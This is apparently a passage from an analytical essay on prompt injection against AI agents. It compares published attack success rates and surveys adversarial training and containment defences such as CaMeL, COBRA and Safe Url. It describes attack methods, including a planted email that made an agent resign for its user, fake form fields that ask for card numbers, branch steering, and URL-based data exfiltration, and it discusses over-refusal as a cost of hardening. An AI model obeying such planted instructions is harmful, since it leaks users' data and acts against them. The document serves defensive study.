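| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
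| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Computer use, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Browser | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Gray Swan test, up to 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser | 0% (of 129) |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that model's card, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own prompt injection test. These are not Anthropic's latest results, because it has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose card also covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

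The rates measure how often planted instructions got the agent to do what the attacker wanted, but not whether the harmful act looked useful for the user's task.

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have worked by the tenth attempt. Some scenarios must therefore have been much easier to attack than others, which the single-attempt rate doesn't show. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

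Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, and they aren't. In earlier tests of its browser extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts per environment. People may find techniques that such a program doesn't have, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' competition.

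Comparing figures from different cards is risky because the tests can change between them. The browser test had 148 scenarios for Mythos Preview and 129 for Opus 5. On coding, VentureBeat reports a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6, while Digital Applied (2026) gives 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 seems more likely to come from a harder test than from a worse model.

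In the Mythos Preview card's comparison of 14 models, attacks on Gemini models succeeded up to 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Do more capable models fall for fewer attacks?

Newer models usually resist planted commands better, but the improvement isn't steady. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, but its resistance in coding and computer use fell between that of Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic then found that Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing.

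Resistance to planted commands can also improve while another weakness gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but also reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

In SecureWebArena, GPT-5 fell for 29 of 30 pop-ups and the older GPT-4o for 26. GPT-5 fell for fewer misleading advertisements (20 of 30, against 26) but slightly more planted instructions (11 of 30, against 9). Only the difference on advertisements is large enough to suggest a real change, and with so few tasks even that could be chance.

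AgentLAB reports lower attack success rates against GPT-5.1 than against GPT-4o. The rate fell from 62.5% to 2.1% for the one-shot attack and from 79.9% to 21.5% for the linked attack, but only from 79.2% to 73.7% for objective drifting. GPT-5.1 improved most against the one-shot attack, which looks most like a command, perhaps because developers have trained models against such commands for longest.

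Linking the harmful act to the task added 17 points to the attack's success rate on GPT-4o and 19 points on GPT-5.1, although the attack succeeded far less often on GPT-5.1 overall. In relative terms, the link raised the success rate by about a quarter on GPT-4o and tenfold on GPT-5.1. Some of that gain comes from the linked attack's extra turns, and measuring how much would require a paired test with the same number of turns in both versions.

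## Training agents to resist

GPT-5.1 resisted planted commands far better than GPT-4o did, perhaps because developers had trained it against them. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers find attacks that work on an agent, train the agent to resist them, and then look for new ones.

### What the loop can teach

In each round, an attacker (a person or another program) searches for inputs that make the agent do harm. The developer adds these inputs to the training data and rewards the agent for resisting them, and preferably for finishing its task as well. The attacker then repeats the search on the improved agent.

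Suppose a shopping agent meets 1,000 checkout pages, of which 20 are fakes. Fifteen of the fakes have a web address that doesn't match the shop's name, and the other five look exactly like real pages. Before training, the agent pays on all 20. Training can teach it to check the address, after which it pays only on the five fakes that are exact copies. Training can also teach the agent when to check further, such as by looking up the shop elsewhere before a large payment, if it rewards the final result and slightly penalizes each check.

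But no number of rounds will teach the agent to spot the five copies from the page alone, and training on them can make the agent worse by causing over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Say a real purchase is worth 1 to the user and paying a thief costs 20. The agent should then pay if fewer than 1 in 21 of these pages are fakes. If half of the training examples are fakes, the agent learns to refuse them all. In use, only 5 of the 985 matching pages are fakes, so each refusal loses the user about 0.89 on average.

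A model can also learn the wrong signs of an attack, such as stock phrases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used 8,400 emails to test two filters trained to recognise injected text. Half of the emails claimed an authority that the user hadn't given, but none used the stock phrases of known attacks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59.

### Nine rounds of Go

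Go should be well suited to adversarial training because the objective is exact, the number of legal moves is limited, and a program that defends itself better gives up nothing its owner wants.

After Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo could lose a whole ring of stones to a weak opponent, its developer set a small share of training games to start from positions with such rings (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent). The original adversary eventually stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against an updated network.

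In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and also ran their own, more intensive training loop. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
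|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

Only rows with the same amount of search are directly comparable, because more search helps KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the network from each round usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but it still lost to new ones. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it beat.

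The training helped somewhat. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions, that adversary almost never won, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at the same setting. New attacks became harder to find and less reliable, but Tseng and colleagues always found one.

Most of the new attacks used rings again, with a different size or different stones inside. People find them about equally easy to defend against, and an expert can explain the defence to a beginner. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Changing the type of neural network didn't solve this. A program built on a vision transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary, even when searching 65,536 positions per move.

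A different kind of attack on the December 2023 network led KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from taking one back. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 at which it is already superhuman.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. Such a collection would be hard to build, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

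### Making a robot harder to steer

The developer of a Go program at least knows that the opponent wants to win, but an attacker who falsifies a robot's observations might want the robot to do almost anything.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) presents an attack that needs only recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants, such as a robot arm closing a window. One network learns to distinguish these recordings from the victim's behaviour under attack. Another learns to make small changes to the victim's observations so that the first network can no longer distinguish the two. Unlike RAT, the attack doesn't need a copy of the victim's network, and one version doesn't need the victim's actions either. Yamabe and colleagues used 20 recorded episodes, but four worked nearly as well.

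The victims were simulated arms trained to do the opposite of what the attacker wanted. When the attacker's goal was to close a window, the attack earned 3,962 points, compared with 4,543 for an arm trained to close it. When the goal was to open a window, the attack earned only 566 of a possible 4,508, so some behaviours are much harder to impose than others.

Ordinary adversarial training helped little on many of the tasks. Two versions trained the arms against attackers who try to lower the arms' reward, but this attacker has a different goal. On the window-closing task, the strongest attack still scored more than 4,000 points against both, compared with 4,505 against an undefended arm.

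Yamabe and colleagues therefore looked for a defence that doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's aim. They proved a limit on what any such attacker can gain:

(*G* / (√2 · *R*))² ≤ (*D*₀ + γ · *D*₁ + γ² · *D*₂ + …) / (1 − γ)

Here *G* is the extra discounted reward the attacker gets by falsifying observations, *R* is an upper limit on his reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. *Dₜ* measures how much the false observations change the robot's choice of action at step *t*. If they barely change its actions, the attacker gains little, whatever his goal. Changes at early steps count most, so when γ is 0.99, a change at step 200 counts for about 13% as much as the same change at the start.

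That weighting comes from discounting the attacker's reward. It suits an attacker who wants a certain behaviour from the start, but suits less well one who only cares where the robot ends up, for example because he is waiting there to capture it with a net gun.

During training, the defence penalises agents for reacting strongly to small changes in observation, and the penalty shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. An older method, SA-PPO, applies the same penalty throughout. Both methods limited the best attack on window closing to about 480 points. Without an attack, arms trained with the newer method earned 28.2% more reward than those trained with SA-PPO, on average over ten tasks.

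This average overstates the new method's typical gain. The median gain is about 13%, and the largest, 97%, comes from the drawer-closing task, where the new defence failed. The best attack on that task scored 4,860 points with the new defence, compared with 4,760 with no defence and 4 with SA-PPO. Without that task, the average gain falls to about 21%.

Neither method would protect much against a lure like the umbrella. The attacker in these experiments could shift each observation by at most 0.3 standard deviations, and a robot can learn to ignore changes that small. When a person suddenly looks half as tall, the change is large, and a drone that ignored such changes couldn't follow anyone.

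### Undoing a poisoned reward

If the attacker tampers with the rewards during training, the agent learns the wrong behaviour however steady its reactions are. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) gave an early defence in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the attacker changes the rewards only as much as needed to make his chosen policy the best by a certain margin, and tampering limited in this way leaves a trace.

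Suppose an agent sees a reward of 1.0 for option A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, and knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.1. B trails A by exactly that margin, so the attacker may have raised A and lowered B by the same unknown amount. He had no reason to change C. If the agent picks A and B equally often, the unknown amount cancels out and the agent gets 0.95 on average, whatever the true rewards are.

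Banihashem and colleagues extend this defense to agents that move through many states. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a four-state example, it scored 0.03, compared with −0.42 for an undefended agent and 0.34 for the best possible policy.

The guarantee holds only if the agent knows the margin or an upper limit on it. It also fails if the attacker changes more than necessary. If he lowers B to 0.5, an agent looking for a gap of 0.1 will conclude that nobody has changed B and choose A every time.

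### Training a model whom to obey

Much of the training for language models concerns whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models often give a developer's instructions no more weight than text from strangers. OpenAI now trains its models to rank system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output, which includes web pages.

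*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simple tasks for training models to resist attacks. In a typical task, a trusted message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranking message to make the model break this rule, testing drafts on the current version of the model in training. A short program checks the answer, so the model can't earn reward by fooling a judge.

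The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack it before and after. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, although they made more attempts on the trained model (an average of 52 per task, up from 33). On OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. But that test used a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues stopped training the model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising.

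The hierarchy also leaves models vulnerable to task-aligned injection, because its formal rule has them follow a lower-ranking instruction whenever it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. An instruction to enter a card number in a form, for example, usually doesn't contradict anything the user has said. This training should therefore help more against goal hijacking than against attacks that work through the user's task.

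### Attackers that learn too

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a repeated process for finding attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser and training the agent to resist them. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response, and then revise the draft. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that succeed and uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

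One attack this model found was an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on his behalf. OpenAI had already given users a retrained agent when it announced this, but it published no success rates.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, trains the attacker and the defending models together. The attacker earns reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earn it for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that an attacker facing a single defender tended to settle on one narrow style of attack, so they used many defenders. The training run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

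OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the planted text for something it has already thought. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than through a web page or file.

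In one of the task-aligned attacks, a coding agent runs a project's checks and gets a false error message attributing their failure to a missing setup step. GPT-5.5 added the step, which would have run a stranger's program, while GPT-5.6 ran the real checks directly. A defence against objective-exploiting attacks needs the sort of judgement GPT-5.6 showed, though this is a single published example.

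Wallace and colleagues also tested how far the resistance would generalise. They trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, and they held back whole sets of tasks, including all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one. The resistance did generalise, but it was far below the 99.95% on direct injections. Grading errors account for some of the gap. The researchers call robustness "far from solved" and say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

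In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on simulated websites against an attacker that was also learning. The attacker earned reward only when it made the agent fail a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

| Tasks completed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from the training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| An attacker the agent had never met | 23.0% | 30.7% |

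Most of the improvement in the last row may come from the agent becoming better at its job. The unfamiliar attacker lowered the agent's completion rate by 52 percentage points before training and 51 afterwards. The tasks it completed under attack rose from 31% to 38% as a share of those it could do without an attack, which is a more favourable way to count. That share may never be able to reach 100%, because Hashmi and colleagues didn't check that every task was still possible after the attack.

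### What the resistance costs

Guo and colleagues included tasks that look as if they call for a refusal but don't, such as one where the password isn't confidential. Leaving these tasks out shows what they prevent:

| Average score, out of 1 | With these tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 0.950 | 0.831 |
| Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests | 0.773 | 0.613 |

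Without them, the model became slightly more resistant and much less useful. A developer who measured only attacks would have chosen the worse model.

Even with these tasks, the model got worse in some respects. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a table headed "No capability regressions" shows its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score falling from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and mathematics scores held up.

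SecAlign, the version of Llama trained to resist injections, sent more unauthorised replies than the original when an email claimed permission. It also sent more when the email made no such claim (85.1% of the time, against 49.8% for the original), so the training doesn't seem to have made it especially susceptible to claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it learned to ignore text that looks like an injection, or learned from examples where no outside action was ever appropriate, and neither would teach it what its user had allowed.

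These costs aren't inevitable. Hashmi and colleagues' agent got better at ordinary tasks, probably because they also trained it on those tasks. OpenAI reports that training with GPT-Red left ordinary capabilities unaffected, and that it tested for over-refusal. OpenAI also reports that its later GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as high-risk, which spares most users the extra refusals but means that a defender flagged by mistake will get them.

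### Harder to fool than people?

OpenAI's stated goal for Atlas is an agent that users can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". One can argue that trained agents will eventually resist deception even better than people do. An agent can train on more scams than anyone meets in a lifetime, and the scams are getting better. Training against GPT-Red exposes an agent to stronger attacks than most criminals would produce. In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

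But these figures compare people and machines as attackers, not as victims. None of these studies tested both on the same false pages and emails, which would be necessary to find out which is harder to fool.

Training can protect an agent against attacks it hasn't seen. GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks from sets it had never trained on, and people found GPT-5 Mini much harder to break after it had trained against a machine. The opposing view, that each round of training covers only the attacks somebody has already found, is therefore too strong if taken literally. The best evidence for it comes from Go, where nine rounds of training weren't enough even under very favourable conditions.

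The value of the training depends on how much a new attack must differ from those used in training before it succeeds. Language models may have an advantage over KataGo, since their training data includes a great deal about fraud and a developer can explain a trick to them in words. But they also face a much wider variety of attacks than the legal moves in Go allow. Agents will probably come to handle common scams better than most people do, but attackers willing to spend enough will probably keep finding tricks that work.

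Those tricks could do more damage to agents than to people. Someone who talks one employee into a bad payment has to start almost from scratch with the next, but an attack that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on thousands of others that run the same model. Even a very low failure rate can therefore lead to large losses if an attacker can find the failures and reuse them. The attacker's gains then depend partly on how quickly the developer notices and releases a retrained model.

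## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Developers can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack, without waiting for a retrained model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for this because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than commands. Input filters usually miss these attacks because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

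OpenAI's example is an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email was disguised as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting. Among ordinary chores, it asked the assistant to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system, and claimed the assistant had full authorisation. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails about new employees.

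### Refund limits and safe links

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and some of the lies will work, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund. Suppose 100 liars succeed and each asks for $500. A limit of $50 per customer cuts the company's loss from $50,000 to $5,000, without anyone having to work out who was lying.

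OpenAI decides where to put limits by looking for sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a stranger. An attacker needs both, and a web agent has to read web pages, so the developer mostly has to restrict the sinks.

An agent can leak a user's private details by opening a link, because the web address itself can contain them. The site's owner can then read them in the server's log, and the user may see nothing unusual. In *Silent Egress* (2026), planted text exploited automatic link previews to make a test agent send unintended requests about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

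OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. For links, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check against an index of public addresses, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An exact address that appears in the index is unlikely to contain this user's data, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. A list of trusted sites would be weaker, because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere.

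An attacker can still leak small amounts of data through public addresses, for example by assigning a fixed address to each character and having the agent visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeat visits within a session to make this harder. It also warns that some of OpenAI's own developers may not use the check because they may not know about it.

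The link check doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy. It also protects only the address, and a card number typed into a form is normally sent separately from the address. Protecting the card number requires a check when the agent enters it.

### Does the act serve the task?

Suppose a hotel emails a guest to ask for feedback and mentions that its survey needs no payment details. The guest tells his agent to complete the survey. The agent has his bank card number from an earlier booking. On the survey's last page, an attacker has added a field for the number and a false notice that the survey can't be submitted without it.

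Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed checking whether an instruction serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful. In their defence, a language model extracts every instruction from the conversation, including those in the agent's own plans and tool outputs. The model scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's goals, from 0 to 1. Task Shield treats an instruction as misaligned only if its scores add up to zero. It then warns the agent and blocks any misaligned tool call.

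Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded 2.07% of the time against a GPT-4o agent, down from 47.69%. The agent also finished 69.8% of its tasks under attack, up from 50.1%.

Scoring actions by how much they contribute to the task works well when the planted instruction is unrelated to it. Emailing the guest's contacts contributes nothing to a hotel survey, so it scores zero. But a task-aligned injection makes the harmful action look like part of the task. Entering a card number "to finish the survey" might score 0.6 and pass. Raising the threshold wouldn't reliably help, because a necessary but indirect step, such as looking up the booking reference, might score only 0.4 and be blocked.

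An example from Jia and colleagues shows why the defence can't ignore every instruction from outside. A user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list includes paying the electricity bill. Paying it serves the user's request, but so would any payment that a stranger added to the list.

### Comparing the page with known facts

Wu and colleagues, who ran the AgentBait tests, built a defence called SUPERVISOR that checks each action between the agent's decision and the browser. At the start of the survey, it extracts the known facts, here that the survey needs no payment details. It also uses the guest's request to set two limits:

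- what the agent may do: browse, make risky clicks such as downloads, or write and submit content
- what the agent may enter: ordinary text, personal details such as a phone number, or sensitive identifiers such as a card number

A satisfaction survey might justify submitting content and entering personal details, but not a card number. When the agent tries to enter one, SUPERVISOR finds that the page contradicts the hotel's email and that the entry exceeds the limit. Either finding is enough to block the entry.

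SUPERVISOR cut the success rate of AgentBait attacks by 78.1% on average, which would leave about 15% of them working. It made tasks take 7.7% longer. The choice of language model for the checks made little difference. Across seven models, attacks still succeeded 16.6% to 18.2% of the time on a sample of 100 tasks.

Agents with SUPERVISOR completed 79.0% of 500 ordinary tasks, compared with 81.7% without it. This suggests few false alarms in general browsing. It is probably weaker evidence for purchases and applications, where an agent often has a good reason to enter sensitive details.

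The test also favours the defence, because every AgentBait attack contains the kind of inconsistency SUPERVISOR checks for, while a convincing fake shop may contain none. SUPERVISOR also made mistakes when requests were vague. When a user said only "complete the form", it allowed personal details and then let a malicious field through. In another case, it treated an office address as ordinary text. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and who could look for more such mistakes.

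### Who asked, and is it necessary?

Xu and colleagues designed action-authorisation separation against their Earn-then-Exploit attack, in which a website gives honest help before making a harmful request. Their defence gives the website no credit for its earlier help. Before any act on a list of sensitive operations, the agent has to make three checks:

- Source: the user or a system rule asked for the act, or the user explicitly endorsed it.
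- Necessity: no safe route would achieve the goal without the act.
- Authorisation: a permission table allows whoever asked for the act to have it done. The table forbids anything it doesn't list.

The agent takes an action only if it passes all three checks. Entering the card number fails each one, because the request came from the page, the survey will go through without the number, and the table doesn't allow survey pages to receive it. The agent should therefore leave the field blank and submit the survey. If there were no safe way to finish, it would report that it couldn't.

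Requiring an action to be necessary is much stricter than Task Shield's condition. Entering the guest in a prize draw might serve his interests, but he can complete the survey without it.

The defence cut Earn-then-Exploit's success rate from 67.9% to zero on ZCode and from 85.7% to zero on Codex, and both agents completed all 56 tasks with it in place. Xu and colleagues did not test it on QwenCode. A simpler prompt, which marked web content as untrusted and restricted sensitive operations to internal procedures, cut the attack's success rate to 17.9% on ZCode and 12.5% on Codex. It also lowered task completion to 69.6% and 83.9%, respectively.

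The perfect completion rate was easier to achieve because every task had a safe route, so the agent could always refuse the harmful action and still finish. The comparison also used only scenarios with an attack, so it can't measure how often the checks would block a sensitive action that the user needs.

Xu and colleagues put the checks in the agent's system prompt, so the model applying them is the same one the attacker is trying to deceive. They report results for the original attack, but not for one revised to get past the checks. A revised attack might claim that the user had already approved the action, much as forged quotations fooled the email assistant in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. Separate software could enforce the permission table more reliably, but it would still need a trustworthy record of who asked for what.

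### Planning before reading the page

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in spring 2025, enforces its limits outside the model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. CaMeL builds on his own earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. For the hotel survey, it would work roughly like this:

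1. A planning model sees the guest's request but not the survey. It writes a short program that opens the survey, answers the questions about his stay and submits the answers.
2. A quarantined model reads the survey and returns the information that the program asks for. It has no tools, so planted text can't make it send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks the tags before each tool call.

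If the program has no step for entering a card number, the page can't add one. But the planner might have written a step that fills in every required field from the guest's profile. That step would also cover the attacker's field, so protecting the card number would depend on the tags. If a policy lets only the hotel's payment system read the card number, the interpreter can block the submission or ask the guest to confirm it.

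According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks. But the protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents was asked to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL without additional data policies. One agent put the summary, including an attacker's planted text, into its instructions to the next. The second agent's planner treated the text as a request from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

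In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. A version that keeps instructions and data separate between agents reduced the rate to zero.

### Steering an agent within its plan

An attacker can also exploit choices already written into the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to write branches for whatever the agent might encounter, such as closing a cookie notice. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The quarantined model detected a notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. This attack, which they call branch steering, exploits the agent's objective without giving it a command, because closing a notice normally helps the agent continue its task.

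*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch steering attacks worked 89.5% of the time on a two-model agent without data limits and 94.4% on an ordinary agent. The paper's defence, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads any page. The limits specify which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform and what values it may send. Software outside the models then checks outgoing requests.

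COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the researchers' own benchmark and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless runs. The attacker in these tests knew how COBRA worked but couldn't see the plan or adapt to it. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful act breaks the limits for that branch, so a perfect result doesn't rule out harm within those limits.

For the hotel survey, COBRA would need an approved description of the site's operations and the data each one accepts. Without one, it can only limit which sites the agent contacts, so the agent could still send a card number to the survey site. In a separate test, all 14 attacks that used an unauthorised operation on a permitted site succeeded without such descriptions and failed with them.

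### A distance limit for drones

Besides the consistency checks that FlyTrap largely evaded, Xie and colleagues discuss several ways to make a drone's tracker harder to fool, but none is ready to use. Adversarial training and methods with mathematical guarantees mostly address image misclassification, so they don't transfer easily to trackers. Altering the picture before the tracker processes it does little against patterns optimised to survive such changes. One method designed for trackers removes the disturbance from each frame, but it is too slow for a drone in flight.

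An independent distance measurement could protect the drone even while the tracker is fooled. Suppose the drone is 12 m away and the umbrella halves the height of the tracker's box. The box then implies a distance of 24 m, while a working range sensor still reads 12 m. The drone can respond to this mismatch by holding its position instead of moving closer. Someone who crouches would cause the same mismatch, but holding position would be sensible then too.

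The sensor has to measure the distance to the person, not to the ground behind them, and an attacker may learn to fool it. But he would have to fool both instruments consistently. Also, some sensor attacks work only at short range, and he could no longer use the umbrella to bring the drone that close.

A minimum distance would limit the damage if the drone moved forward anyway. A 10 m minimum would keep the DJI Mini 4 Pro beyond the 9 m reach of a net gun. The drone would have to enforce this with the range sensor, because a limit based on box size would fail whenever the box was wrong. It would also have to start braking before it reached the minimum distance. At the 5 m/s recorded in one test, a drone that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before reacting.

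The lighter drones follow their subject from about 2 m away, so they couldn't stay out of a net gun's range without losing the close shots that people buy them for. A minimum distance could also give an attacker a new objective to exploit. If the drone backs away whenever someone comes too close, a person could walk towards it and force it back into a wall. Hovering in place would avoid this, but would let the person reach it.

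### What the limits cost

Asking the user to approve risky actions helps only if the user reads the requests. OpenAI cautions that frequent warnings can train people to click through them. If an agent asked for 50 approvals a week and one in 1,000 hid an attack, the user would see an attack about once every 20 weeks, after approving hundreds of harmless requests. A deceived agent may also describe the action misleadingly. Safe Url partly avoids this by showing the user the actual information that would leave the conversation. COBRA asks for some missing values, such as an account number, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

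Limits also work badly when nobody can say in advance what a task will involve. Foerster and colleagues' plans for screen tasks had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Vague requests required even more branches. Zingrillo and colleagues measured how many of 361 computer tasks agents completed within five attempts:

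| Model | Ordinary agent | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B (GPT-5 does the planning for COBRA) | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The small model did better with COBRA because a much stronger model planned its work. The other two models completed about a quarter to two-fifths fewer tasks. That loss may be reasonable for a company handling payments, but someone who wants help tidying a spreadsheet would probably turn the protection off.

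Even well-enforced limits allow some harm. A fraudster who can get only $50 per account may open 100 accounts. The company could cap total daily refunds, but then he could use up the cap and leave honest customers without refunds. COBRA has similar gaps. If a checkout request contains only item codes, COBRA can't check the price that the agent saw on the page. It also can't distinguish an offensive comment from a polite one when both go to the same permitted address.
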